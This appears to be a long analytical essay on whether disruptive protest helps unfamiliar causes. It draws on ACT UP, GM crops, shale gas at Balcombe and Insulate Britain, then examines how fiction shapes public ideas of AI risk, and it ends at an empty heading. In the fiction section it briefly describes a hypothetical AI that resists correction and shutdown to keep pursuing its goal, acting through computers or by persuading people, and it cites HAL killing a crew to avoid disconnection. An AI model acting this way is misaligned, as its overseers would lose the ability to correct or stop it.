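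An AI company's office is a more logical target than a motorway for a protest about AI risk, but the location doesn't fully explain the protest. The billing clerk in Ohio, who worries about software taking over her work and a data centre near her house, could walk past activists blocking the company's entrance and assume they were there about jobs or electricity. She would know they blamed the company, but she would need a banner or a news report to learn that they were afraid of losing control of AI.

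## ACT UP and the neglect of AIDS

Supporters of disruptive protest often cite ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, whose members blocked a government agency, sneaked into the New York Stock Exchange and interrupted a mass. The American government neglected AIDS for years and then met several of the group's demands. The case is a weaker test of the attention argument than it appears, because nearly every American had heard of AIDS before ACT UP formed in New York in March 1987. The unfamiliar part of its cause was how researchers and officials tested and approved drugs.

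### What Americans knew by early 1987

Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, counted 6,694 news stories about AIDS in three national newspapers and on three television networks. Their count runs from June 1981, when doctors first reported the disease, to December 1988. They found three points at which coverage jumped to a new level:

| Period | Stories per month | What began the period |
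|---|---|---|
| June 1981 to April 1983 | about 3 | First reports of the disease |
| May 1983 to June 1985 | 24 | A medical journal's suggestion that household contact might spread AIDS |
| July 1985 to January 1987 | 112 | The cases of Rock Hudson and Ryan White |
| February 1987 to December 1988 | 168 | Disputes over compulsory testing and privacy |

Hudson was a film star whose hospital disclosed in July 1985 that he had AIDS. White was a 13-year-old with AIDS whose right to attend school became a national controversy a month later. Stories about them made up only a small part of the increase. Rogers and colleagues think the cases mattered mainly because they changed how journalists saw the disease, which had until then seemed to threaten only gay men, drug users and haemophiliacs.

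All three jumps in coverage came before ACT UP's first demonstration, on 24 March 1987. The group may have helped to keep coverage high after that, but so did the death of the entertainer Liberace and arguments about condom advertising. Rogers and colleagues did not count stories about protests separately, and their series ends only two months after ACT UP's first national action, before its best-known protests of 1989.

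Awareness of AIDS rose even earlier than coverage did. By mid-1983, 92 percent of Americans had heard of the disease, and by early 1986, 98 percent had. Knowledge of how it spread also improved. Between April 1985 and March 1987, the share who knew that a blood transfusion could transmit the virus rose from 84 to 97 percent, while the share who thought a sneeze could do so fell from 22 to 11 percent.

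The share of poll respondents who called AIDS the country's most important health problem jumped from 33 percent in late 1986 to 70 percent in April 1987. This is weak evidence that ACT UP raised public concern, because the group was only a few weeks old in April and coverage of AIDS had already jumped in February, when a federal health official recommended testing everyone who entered a hospital or applied to marry.

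Many people feared or despised those who had AIDS. News stories from these years describe health workers who refused to treat patients and people who called AIDS a punishment from God. Yet by early 1987 about two-thirds of Americans thought the government was spending too little on the disease.

It is harder to say how much the public knew about drug testing. Rogers and colleagues sorted the news into 13 topics, and none was specifically about drug trials or approval. The poll results they report are about how the virus spreads, what the government spends and how people behave. Very few Americans could probably have explained the rules ACT UP wanted to change.

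### The Food and Drug Administration, October 1988

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required evidence that a drug was safe and effective before companies could sell it in the United States, and people with AIDS were dying while researchers gathered that evidence. On 11 October 1988, ACT UP and its allies blocked the agency's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996), the main scholarly history of AIDS treatment activism, puts the crowd at more than 1,000 and the arrests at 200. A newspaper report from that month, *1000 Challenge FDA; 176 Arrested* (1988), gives a lower count of arrests.

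The protesters wanted access to drugs as soon as they passed Phase I trials, the first tests in people, which mainly check safety. They also wanted researchers to stop giving some patients a placebo, an inactive pill, and to open trials to women, drug users and people of colour. ACT UP's New York chapter had explained these demands to its members in a 35-page handbook, which its media committee summarised for journalists. Small groups then planned scenes for the cameras. Some protesters lay on the ground with mock tombstones, one reading "I got the placebo. R.I.P."

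At least some newspapers took notice of the demand. The Los Angeles Times' *Police Arrest AIDS Protesters Blocking Access to FDA Offices* mentioned it in the first sentence, and a smoke bomb and a broken window only much later. Two days after the protest, a *Wall Street Journal* editorial contrasted people who had plenty of time with people who had little left to live. The *Journal* had its own reason to sympathize, since it had long wanted looser rules for drug companies.

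Two weeks later, ACT UP's representatives met FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer in the group, told Epstein that the protest "was theater and we knew it was theater". At the meeting, the representatives raised a few priorities instead of their full list of demands.

### The New York Stock Exchange, September 1989

AZT was then the only approved drug that attacked the virus itself. Its maker, Burroughs Wellcome, charged $8,000 to $10,000 a year for it, according to The Front Page (1989), a North Carolina newspaper. In April 1989, four activists sealed themselves inside an office at the company's headquarters, and sheriff's deputies broke through a wall to remove them. ACT UP demanded a price cut of at least 25 percent. The company was still refusing on 5 September, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database.

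On 14 September, seven ACT UP members used false credentials to enter the stock exchange, where they sounded horns and hung a banner reading "Sell Wellcome". Urban Archive counts 350 people at a rally outside, while POZ's timeline *All in Good Time* gives 1,000. *New York Newsday* put the protest on its front page (Davis, 2017). Three days later Wellcome cut the price of AZT by 20 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AZT Maker Gives $1 Million to Research* (1992). That brought the price to about $6,400 a year.

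This is the closest match in time between an ACT UP protest and a concession, but the company was under other pressure. The broadcast *Surviving but Going Broke* (1989) describes how the San Francisco AIDS Foundation lobbied over the price. In August, a federal trial had also found that AZT delayed AIDS in infected people who had no symptoms. This added about 600,000 potential American customers to the 50,000 people then living with AIDS. The company could therefore cut its price and still expect to earn far more than before.

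The larger market made a price cut affordable, but it does not explain the timing. The company already knew about the trial when it refused to lower the price on 5 September, and it changed its mind within two weeks. The protest very probably hastened the cut, unless managers had already decided on one and were waiting to announce it. Either way, the protesters demanded a lower price, which the public could easily understand and one company could grant.

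### St Patrick's Cathedral, December 1989

On 10 December 1989, ACT UP and an abortion-rights group protested at St Patrick's Cathedral in New York. They objected to the Catholic Church's positions on AIDS, homosexuality and abortion, and especially to Archbishop John O'Connor's opposition to teaching safe sex. The Los Angeles Times' *Catholic AIDS Policy Protested in N.Y.; 111 Held* estimated the crowd outside at 4,500, while the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Stop the Church*, an archive of participants' accounts, says over 7,000. Inside, protesters shouted and lay down in the aisles during mass. Police arrested 111 people, 43 of them in the cathedral.

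One protester, a former altar boy named Tom Keane, took a communion wafer and crumbled it. Catholics believe the consecrated wafer is the body of Christ, so this offended them far more than an interrupted sermon. The Catholic League says he spat it on the floor, which Keane denies, according to Gay in the 80s (2019). Mayor Ed Koch, who was in the congregation, complained of "fascist tactics", and some ACT UP members also condemned what Keane had done.

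The participants' archive describes the protest as the group's most notorious and the first to bring it worldwide attention. According to EBSCO's account, the media swept aside ACT UP's reasons for being there. This overstates the first day's news, since the *Los Angeles Times* named the Church's policies on AIDS and abortion in its opening sentence, but it is more accurate about the commentary that followed. Time's *In A Rage over AIDS* called the events a "sacrilegious scene", and a *New York Times* editorial dwelt on the interrupted service and the wafer. The Church did not change its teaching on contraception or homosexuality.

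### Target and backlash

In both protests, people could see how the target related to the aim. The FDA controlled access to drugs, and O'Connor was a prominent opponent of the education that ACT UP wanted. Action logic therefore explains only part of the difference in how people reacted.

The FDA protest mostly disrupted employees of the agency that the protesters blamed, some of whom police sent home. The cathedral protest instead disrupted worshippers, many of whom had no say in Church policy. The protesters had also entered a sacred place, so a viewer could agree with them about condoms and still feel that they had wronged the congregation.

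The targets also differed in what they could concede. FDA officials could change a procedure without giving up a principle, and their critics on the right also wanted the change. To meet ACT UP's demands, O'Connor would have had to contradict his Church. A protest at the cathedral could embarrass him or rally people who already agreed with ACT UP, but it had little chance of winning a concession.

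Two events are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered, and angry editorials do not measure public opinion. The backlash also did not stop ACT UP's work on drug trials. In October 1990, ten months after the mass, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles that endorsed much of what the group's treatment experts had asked for.

### How activists turned attention into proposals

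Most of these experts had no scientific training. Jim Eigo had a background in the arts, and Mark Harrington wrote film scripts. Harrington stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Iris Long, a pharmaceutical chemist, taught newcomers. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) quotes an activist who said that people with AIDS had become their own "clinicians, researchers, lobbyists, drug smugglers, pharmacists".

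Louis Lasagna, a specialist in clinical trials, chaired a government committee on drug approval. In early 1989, about 50 ACT UP activists came to a hearing in what he considered bizarre clothes and dangled their watches to show that time was running out. But they also seemed to have read everything he had ever written.

Their best-known proposal was parallel track. Normally, a drug that had passed Phase I went into a larger controlled trial, and patients who did not qualify or lived too far away had to wait until it ended. Under parallel track, those patients could get the drug free during the trial.

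Many researchers feared that nobody would join a trial if they could get the drug outside it. Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral drug division, argued that early access to unproven drugs could slow or stop the research that later patients would depend on. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a separate San Francisco group, argued in 1988 that restricting access undermined the trials, because patients who joined only to get the drug would cheat. Some were already sharing pills so that nobody got only the placebo, and others dropped out when they discovered they were on the placebo.

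If patients in the placebo group secretly take the drug being tested, a trial can miss the drug's effect. Suppose 100 patients are given a drug and 100 a placebo, and 10 in the drug group and 20 in the placebo group fall ill. If half of the placebo group secretly obtains the drug, only about 15 of that group fall ill. The difference between the groups shrinks from 10 patients to 5, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the drug does not work.

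Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS research, endorsed parallel track in June 1989. He said he no longer thought it necessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to get patients into trials. He later told Epstein that he had announced his support without clearing it in Washington first, expecting to apologise afterwards. According to the POZ timeline, about 5,000 patients soon received ddI while it was still in trials.

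In its 1989 manifesto, *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, ACT UP also demanded full voting membership on every body that ran the federal programme. Epstein (1995) reports in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* that activists did become voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug development at the National Institutes of Health.

These victories changed procedures but did not always help patients. In an account for the Treatment Action Group, an activist who sat on an FDA advisory panel in 1992 recalls voting to approve the drug ddC because people were desperate, not because it looked effective. He judges that ddC had no benefits and that ddI's were short-lived. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a participant says the group quickly realised that patients needed rigorous evidence as well as access.

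### Changes already under way

Several changes that people credit to ACT UP began without it. Congress had roughly doubled AIDS funding every year since 1983. The FDA announced a plan to give some dying patients unapproved drugs in March 1987, the month the group formed. In July 1988, three months before the blockade, the agency let people import small amounts of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. ACT UP probably had some part in that decision, since its members filled the front rows when FDA commissioner Frank Young announced it. But "buyers clubs" were already importing such drugs in bulk, and Young admitted the law was hard to enforce against dying people.

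Conservatives at the Heritage Foundation think tank and in the Reagan White House were pushing in the same direction, because they wanted to weaken the FDA's power over drug companies. A Republican administration could therefore concede faster access to drugs without abandoning its own programme. Barr recalled that ACT UP worried about helping the conservatives, though not enough to stop.

The case for ACT UP's influence is strongest on parallel track. Eigo and other New York members developed the idea. Fauci, the responsible official, first resisted it, then adopted it publicly and gave the activists' reasons for doing so. He told the *Washington Post* in 1989 that much of their criticism had turned out to be "absolutely valid". He may have been generous to people he needed to work with, but he was also admitting that his own institute had been wrong.

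Activists added force to an argument about trial design that others had already made. They wanted researchers to admit a wider range of patients and let patients take other medicines during a trial. Cancer researchers commonly did both. Rebecca Smith of ACT UP said that statisticians had been "trying to say a lot of these things for years". Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the federal AIDS trials, agreed that activists and statisticians wanted much the same thing.

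Researchers also had a practical reason to listen to activists. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people for trials of ddI and found only 3 who met the entry rules. Activists knew which trials patients would join and which rules they would break, and could encourage or discourage enrolment. Protest may have got activists a first meeting, but their influence over patients made them useful long afterwards. Few groups campaigning for obscure causes have anything comparable to offer.

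The opinion polls that Rogers and colleagues collected cannot isolate ACT UP's effect on the public. They end in 1988 and track views of the disease while the epidemic, the news and government policy were all changing. A better test would compare what people said about drug approval and ACT UP just before and just after a protest.

Rogers and colleagues tested whether coverage drove federal spending. They found no effect over the whole period, but from February 1987 onwards more coverage predicted slightly higher spending three months later. Both results are weak evidence, because the researchers had only yearly budgets and divided them evenly across the months.

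For parallel track to succeed, officials and researchers had to understand a technical proposal, but the public did not have to understand or support it. ACT UP's work on drug trials is therefore better evidence that protest can help experts get a hearing than that it can teach the public about an unfamiliar problem.

### Whether ACT UP had less reputation to lose

One could argue that ACT UP had little to lose by offending people, because so many of them already looked down on gay men and drug users. A blockade cannot lower a viewer's opinion of a group if that opinion is already as low as it can go. On this view, we can learn little from ACT UP about campaigners who start with a clean reputation.

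This is partly true. Respectability had not protected people with AIDS from discrimination, so they had little to gain from behaving quietly. Many ACT UP members were also ill or had lost close friends, and an arrest was minor by comparison.

But public opinion could still have got worse. Two-thirds of the public wanted more spending on AIDS, and Hudson and White had led many people to sympathise with patients. A protest could reduce that sympathy, even for children and haemophiliacs who had nothing to do with ACT UP. Prejudice can also make a protest more damaging, because a viewer who already distrusts gay men may take one crumbled wafer as proof that he was right. The members who criticised Keane evidently thought the group had something to lose.

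ACT UP's reputation with scientists improved. Ellenberg recalled being almost afraid to approach the activists at a 1989 conference in Montreal because of their earrings and "funny hair". She took a copy of their research agenda anyway, found parts of it sensible and later invited them to join her group of statisticians.

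## Protests over GM crops, shale gas and home insulation

The public had already heard of AIDS when ACT UP protested. British campaigners have used disruption over less familiar subjects, including genetically modified (GM) crops and shale gas. In both of those cases they wanted to stop a technology, which creates a possibility that the attention and stigma arguments don't cover.

A bad first impression can help activists who oppose an unfamiliar technology, but not those who ask for an unfamiliar policy. Someone who first hears of shale gas from a news report about people blocking a drilling site may dislike the protesters, but may instead dislike shale gas, having just learned that some people would risk arrest to stop it. Someone who first hears of a home insulation programme from people sitting on a motorway may dislike the protesters or the programme, and neither reaction helps the campaign.

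### GM crops, 1996 to 2000

Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that draws lessons for AI protests, says the European public was largely unaware of GM technology in the mid-1980s. It is unclear how much awareness had grown by March 1996, when GM crops arrived in Europe.

Activists blocked ships carrying GM crops, occupied the headquarters of the biotechnology company Monsanto while dressed as superheroes, and destroyed crops in test fields. Destroying crops is more extreme than blocking ships, but much of the destruction was not meant to attract attention. Harrison cites O'Brien (2021), who found that 33 of 50 direct actions against British field tests were covert. The activists wanted to make trials too expensive to run, and field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

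The best-known British raid was an open one. In July 1999, Greenpeace activists destroyed part of a GM maize trial in Norfolk, and in September 2000 a jury acquitted them of criminal damage. The verdict may have encouraged other activists, but it came too late to explain the change in public opinion, which surveys had recorded by 1999:

| Country | Opposed to GM crops or food, 1996 | Opposed, 1999 |
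|---|---|---|
| Britain | 33% | 51% |
| France | 46% | 65% |
| Greece | 51% | 81% |

Opposition rose in nearly every country in the European Union, and it rose more in Greece than in Britain. British raids and newspapers can hardly explain that difference, so much of the change probably had causes that the countries shared. Protest could be one of them, because campaigners were active in many countries. A food scare and news about cloning could be others, though neither concerned the safety of GM food. In March 1996, the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, which gave the public a reason to distrust official assurances about food. In February 1997, scientists presented Dolly, the cloned sheep, and this may have made genetic science in general seem unnatural.

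Harrison thinks these events and the activists together produced a surge of increasingly hostile coverage of GM food, and that its tone mattered more than its quantity. In early 1999, the *Daily Mail* and the *Independent on Sunday* both campaigned against GM food. Readers whose newspaper already calls the crops "Frankenfoods" have less reason to see the activists who pull them up as villains.

Friends of the Earth lobbied supermarkets. The supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large chains did the same in the spring of 1999. That June, five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, starting an unofficial moratorium across the European Union. Harrison credits protest with much of this, but also cites sympathetic Green parties in government and rules that let individual countries block approvals.

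These figures show that people turned against the technology while activists were attacking it, but not what people thought of the activists or whether opinion changed after any particular raid.

A commenter on Harrison's post complained that it didn't say Europe's restrictions on GM crops were a mistake. Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated them and that scientists consider GM food safe. An unfamiliar technology can evidently get a bad reputation whether or not it deserves one.

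### Shale gas at Balcombe, 2013

Shale gas companies extract gas by fracking, or pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to crack it. In the summer of 2013, protesters gathered at Balcombe, a village in West Sussex, to stop the company Cuadrilla from drilling. Cuadrilla did no fracking there and said it had found oil, but people still connected the site with shale gas (UPI, 2013).

Researchers at the University of Nottingham had been surveying the public about shale gas since March 2012, so they could compare opinion before and after the protest. They used a quiz question to measure familiarity with shale gas, instead of asking people how much they had heard about it. Respondents read about a fossil fuel that companies extract by fracking and picked its name from a list of shale gas, coal, tar-sand oil, xenon gas and an invented "boromic gas" (O'Hara, Humphrey and colleagues, 2015, *Public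 Perception of Shale Gas Extraction in the UK*). The opinion results include only people who picked shale gas.

| | July 2013 | September 2013 | September 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could identify shale gas | 62.2% | 64.7% | 74.9% |
| Of these, would allow extraction | 58.3% | 54.1% | 46.5% |
| Of these, would not | 18.8% | 23.9% | 36.1% |
| Of these, linked it with water contamination | 35.2% | 41.4% | 48% |
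| Supporters who could identify it, per 1,000 adults | 363 | 350 | 348 |
| Opponents who could identify it, per 1,000 adults | 117 | 155 | 270 |

The Balcombe protest did little to make shale gas better known. The share of people who could identify it had already risen from 37.6 percent in March 2012 to 62.2 percent in July 2013, and it rose only another 2.5 points by September, which could be chance. Most people had therefore heard of shale gas before the protest, though they may not have heard sustained criticism of it until then.

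Opinion changed more than familiarity did. Support for extraction had been rising since June 2012, when the researchers first asked about it, but it fell after the protest. Some of the fall could have come from including people who had only just learned what shale gas was. But even if all of them opposed extraction, that would have lowered support only to about 56 percent, and it fell to 54.1 percent.

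The last two rows of the table, which combine familiarity with opinion, show that the number of shale gas supporters fell by about 4 percent between July 2013 and September 2015, while the number of opponents more than doubled. Some people may have changed sides in each direction, but overall, the new opponents came from people who had been undecided or had not known what shale gas was.

The protest plausibly caused much of the first shift. Water contamination was a main theme at Balcombe, and the share of people who linked shale gas with it rose by 6 points in two months, after falling for more than a year. But University of Nottingham's *Shale gas loses support following Balcombe protests* (2013) reports that people became less likely to link shale gas with earthquakes, which had worried them since two tremors near Blackpool in 2011. A general turn against the industry would probably have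 raised both fears. However, people also became slightly less likely to call the gas cheap, and price had little to do with the protesters' message.

The researchers sometimes overstated the case. In Drill or Drop's *Shale gas is the new nuclear* (2015), Sarah O'Hara calls Balcombe "the turning-point", and her colleague Mathew Humphrey says that "every single one" of the indicators that had been moving in favour of shale gas turned down. The researchers ran no survey between July and September 2013, so it is hard to separate the effect of the protest from that of other news that summer. Carbon Brief's *The battle of Balcombe, misinformation and not much on climate change* mentions reports that the government had granted fracking licences in 13 cabinet ministers' constituencies, which may have worried people who lived nowhere near Balcombe.

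Many opinions about shale gas were also weak. *Polls show shale gas is more popular in theory than practice* (Webster, 2014) describes three other polls from August 2013 in which only about 30 to 40 percent were in favour. Some of these polls, unlike the Nottingham researchers' poll, let people choose "neither". In a government survey published a few months later, 48 percent neither supported nor opposed shale gas.

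Support for extraction kept falling after the protesters had gone home, to 52.2 percent in January 2014 and 46.5 percent in September 2015, although such weak opinions might have been expected to recover. This fits Druckman and Bolsen's finding that people with a clear first opinion of a new technology interpret later facts to suit it. It also fits a simpler explanation, that people kept hearing bad news about shale gas. Lancashire's council refused Cuadrilla permission to frack in June 2015, after a long public argument, and falling oil and gas prices made a new source of gas seem less necessary. In the University of Nottingham's *Support for fracking is at an all-time low, says new survey*, O'Hara and her colleagues suggested that lower energy prices might partly explain why the downturn lasted longer than they had expected.

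### Insulate Britain, 2021

On 13 September 2021, 92 people sat down at five junctions of the M25 motorway. The Guardian's *'We'll be hated, but it will stir things up'* (2022) reports that around 150 people took part over the next two months. The protesters wanted the government to pay for insulating all social housing by 2025 and to adopt a legally binding plan to make every home in Britain energy-efficient by 2030.

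Home insulation was a neglected but familiar issue. Boris Johnson's government had won an election on a promise to spend £9.2 billion on energy-efficient buildings, and had recently scrapped a grant scheme for homes after six months. In an older ComRes poll, reported by edie, 79 percent of adults supported subsidies for insulating homes. Very few people can have known the details of the protesters' plan, but everyone could understand its purpose.

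The group's name may have helped with this, since anybody who could repeat it knew roughly what the protesters wanted. Steerpike, a column in *The Spectator*, argues the opposite, citing a poll of 1,500 people taken nine days into the campaign. It contrasts the 55 percent who knew a great deal or a moderate amount about the protests with the 16 percent who had heard a great deal about their purpose. But another 39 percent had heard a moderate amount about the purpose, so the comparable figure is also 55 percent. People therefore claimed to know as much about the aim as about the blockades. Some of them may have been exaggerating, since nobody asked them to state the demand. In the survey about Just Stop Oil, 93 percent of respondents could not state that group's demand.

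Most people opposed the protests from the start, and opposition grew as they continued. According to LBC's *Eco-mob's M25 protests opposed by almost three quarters of Brits* (2021), opposition rose from 59 percent in mid-September to 72 percent in early October, while support fell from 25 to 18 percent. YouGov, which ran both polls, found that 58 percent of people who considered the environment a top issue were also opposed. The share who thought the group was harming its own cause rose from 64 to 73 percent, but these respondents were only predicting how other people would react, and many of them may have kept supporting insulation themselves.

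Polls on home insulation show no sign of the predicted damage. In September 2021, the New Economics Foundation (2021) found 65 percent in favour of a national taskforce to upgrade homes and 7 percent against. In ECIU's *MP polling on support for insulation schemes*, from 2025, 69 percent favoured improving home insulation. Both organisations campaign on the subject, and they asked different questions, so the polls could not detect a fall of a few points. They would very probably have shown a collapse in support comparable to the group's unpopularity.

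The evidence on news coverage is weaker than the campaign's supporters imply. The Climate Emergency Fund, which paid for the group's launch, claims in *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* that the protests produced hundreds of press hits and quickly put insulation at the top of the political conversation. But a count of press hits would include any articles about traffic jams as well as those about insulation. More independent observers claim less. The University of Bristol's *Insulate Britain*, written during the campaign, points out that a small group had got its demands printed in national newspapers, and Davis (2022), in *Just Stop Oil*, says there is evidence that insulation rose up the policy agenda afterwards. A good test would count articles about insulation that don't mention the group, before and after September 2021.

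The government did not give way during the protests. In October 2021, it published a strategy on heating and buildings that mostly repeated existing policies on insulation, according to Peace News (2022). The following February, the group announced that it had failed. Russia then invaded Ukraine, energy bills soared, and in November 2022 the government set aside £6 billion for insulation. Hundal (2022) writes in *Remember Insulate Britain* that politicians had treated insulation as a marginal issue until the invasion. The protests may have made it easier for ministers to think of insulation when they needed an answer to high bills, but insulation had been in their own manifesto, so they hardly needed protesters to suggest it.

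### What people came to dislike

Of the three cases, Balcombe best supports the idea that a bad impression can attach to a technology instead of its opponents. People who heard about the protest seem to have become warier of shale gas, particularly of the danger the protesters were warning about. But the questions O'Hara and colleagues describe were all about the gas. People may have come to dislike the protesters as well, in which case the stigma attached to both.

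The GM case has the same gap, and food scares might also have turned people against the crops without any activism. Insulate Britain has the opposite gap. Its polls show clearly that people disliked the protesters and that this dislike did not spread far to the policy. But most people already approved of insulating homes, so we learn little about what happens when a blockade introduces a policy that nobody has heard of. The other two cases don't test this either.

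The protests also differed in whom they inconvenienced. Protesters at Balcombe obstructed a drilling company, while Insulate Britain held up thousands of drivers. Someone watching from Manchester had little reason to resent the Balcombe protesters but could easily imagine being stuck behind Insulate Britain. This might explain the difference in public reactions, without any distinction between technologies and policies. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how the public reacted to a group that blocked motorways to stop an unfamiliar technology.

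Two campaigns against familiar things are evidence against a broader version of the claim. Danes who read about activists blocking a motorway became more supportive of new motorways, and British opinion moved for a time towards new oil and gas licences while Just Stop Oil was campaigning against them. People know what motorways and petrol do for them, so a protest may remind them of what they could lose. Harrison makes a related point about GM food, which offered shoppers almost nothing except slightly lower prices and was less popular than medical uses of similar techniques. But benefits don't always protect a technology. Most people who recognised shale gas in July 2013 thought it was cheap, and opinion still turned against it.

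The distinction is also not a sharp one. A viewer who learns that ministers have dropped a scheme to fix the country's draughty homes may blame the ministers, which would help the protesters. A campaign to stop a technology usually also asks for a policy, such as a ban, and people can come to dislike the policy itself.

### Harrison's comparison between GM crops and AI

Harrison wrote his post in 2023, when the first groups were protesting about catastrophic risks from AI. He asked whether protest could lead the United States to pause AI development unilaterally within about five years. He surveyed six historians and spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops, but only about 10 on what that history implies for AI. He discloses that he had taken part in AI protests.

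Harrison chose GM crops because, like AI, they were new, promised large profits to powerful companies, and had not caused an obvious disaster. European opinion and policy on GM crops still changed within a few years, and he found no anti-GM demonstrations in the late 1990s with tens of thousands of people. He infers that a small movement can win. He is more pessimistic about an AI pause, mainly because AI protesters had no allies in power who supported one, whereas GM protesters had the Green parties.

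The comparison shows that governments can hold back a profitable technology before it has done obvious harm. It is much weaker evidence that protest makes them do so, since Harrison picked one successful campaign and did not compare it with similar campaigns that failed. He also notes that countries did not see GM crops as an arms race, that European governments could restrict them without an international treaty, and that shoppers could refuse to buy them. He considers a boycott of AI infeasible because it is in so many products.

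Harrison also considers how protesters might alienate people who agree with them. GM protesters had no allies at Monsanto to lose, but some researchers at AI companies share AI protesters' fears. He opposes sabotaging the supply of computer chips and suggests that groups consider disrupting prominent AI events, though he is unsure whether this too would alienate those researchers.

The analogy between GM food and AI is weakest in how familiar the public is with each. Few Europeans in 1996 had knowingly eaten GM food, so campaigners and newspapers could supply most of what they knew about it. By late 2025, nearly half of American voters were using AI at least monthly. They would weigh a blockade's message against their own experience of AI, which for many includes some benefit, and they might react as the Danes did to a protest against motorways.

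Harrison replies that a pause on training future models would not take away the systems people already use. That is true, and because nobody has used those future models yet, people could more easily form a bad impression of them than of the chatbot on their phone. But protesters would have to make the difference clear in whatever space a news report gives them. Viewers who think the protesters want to ban existing chatbots may see the protesters as the threat.

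## What people already believe about AI from fiction

People who see a protest about AI may already know the idea of dangerous AI from films. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, decades before anyone blocked the entrance of an AI company. The stigma argument's first premise is that disruption is the first thing many people learn about a cause. If most people first came across the idea of dangerous AI in films, the premise is wrong about that idea, though disruption may still be the first thing they learn about the protesters and their demand.

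### How a schema fills gaps

A schema is a stored set of expectations that people use to interpret something new. If a friend says he ate out last night, you assume without being told that he ordered from a menu and paid at the end, because you have a schema for restaurants.

Suppose a commuter with no special interest in AI passes a placard that reads "AI could cause extinction", with no explanation of what kind of AI, why it would harm anyone or how it could. She has seen films in which machines turn on people, so she fills the gaps from those. She imagines an AI that becomes conscious, comes to hate humans and builds robots with guns, and she may well assume that the protester believes this too.

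Researchers who worry about losing control of AI mostly have a different scenario in mind, in which a system pursues a goal that differs slightly from the one its developers intended and resists correction because being switched off would stop it from reaching that goal. The system would not need to hate anyone, and it would not need a body because it could act through computers or by paying and persuading people.

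*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) says that *The Terminator* and similar films have crowded out this account, and that most essayists on the risks of superhuman AI explicitly reject the robot uprising. It considers some fictional machines more rational, including the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of a spaceship's crew after it learns that they plan to disconnect it. This is fairly close to what the researchers fear, so some films could give viewers a useful schema.

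### Where people's picture of AI comes from

The most detailed evidence on fictional stories about AI predates ChatGPT. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom for *Scary Robots* and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 percent described computers doing something like thinking or learning, and 25 percent mentioned robots. Some just wrote "scary" or "creepy".

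Only 14 people mentioned fiction. They most often named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a film about a robot boy who wants his adoptive mother to love him, and only two named *The Terminator*. But people can use a schema without remembering where they got it, so asking them to describe AI would probably miss some of fiction's influence.

Cave and colleagues also asked whether people had come across eight common hopes and fears about AI in the media or in conversation. Forty-four percent recognised the one the researchers called "Uprising". In the survey, the wording was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". It didn't mention robots or a rebellion, so some of these people may have been thinking of a news story about a computer winning at chess.

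Later surveys suggest that people who use AI picture it in more ordinary ways. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common compared it to a tool, a brain or a search engine, at about 10 percent each. Comparisons to robots made up 8 percent and became more common over the period, but few were frightening. On average, the robot comparisons scored as warm and competent, as did almost every other kind of metaphor.

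These numbers probably understate fear, because the researchers asked for a metaphor for how AI *works*. Someone can compare a chatbot to a helpful assistant and still worry about what later systems might do. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a report based on a December 2025 survey, found that brains and machines were again the most common images in Britain. Monsters and other mythical beings made up 12 percent of women's images and 9 percent of men's.

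### Whether fiction makes people afraid

People who picture robots when they think of AI may not have learned to fear it from films. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, wondered whether anyone would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films (quoted in ICDS, 2018). The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested a version of this question and describe the results in Good Authority.

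Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would have the films in mind, and half answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's views. Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

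People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just answered the questions about films. The first result could be because people who distrust machines enjoy films that match their views. That doesn't explain the second result as easily, so fiction probably does affect the views of devoted fans. It doesn't necessarily turn them against every technology, though, since other surveys have linked watching science fiction with *support* for AI and gene editing.

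The experiment tests the effect of a brief reminder of films, not of a lifetime of watching them. If nearly everyone already associates armed machines with the Terminator, a list of film titles will add little, and the experiment would find no effect even if films had caused the fear. To test whether they did, researchers would need people who had never come across such stories, and there can't be many of them in the United States.

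Other evidence suggests that films are not the main source of people's fear. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition to autonomous weapons was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military, who should depend least on Hollywood for information. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that people grew more pessimistic about AI's effect on society after chatbots became popular, while more people said they understood the technology. Films about evil computers had been around for decades, so they don't explain why pessimism grew then.

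*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI in general was beneficial. Moral opposition to letting machines decide whom to kill mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal weapons. This is only indirect evidence about fiction, because the "killer robots" in the title refer to that moral objection, not to films. But the survey suggests that people judge an unfamiliar kind of AI partly by the kinds they know.

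I think many people get their images of dangerous AI from fiction, but that fiction accounts for less of their worry than critics of that worry tend to assume.

### The advantage for protesters

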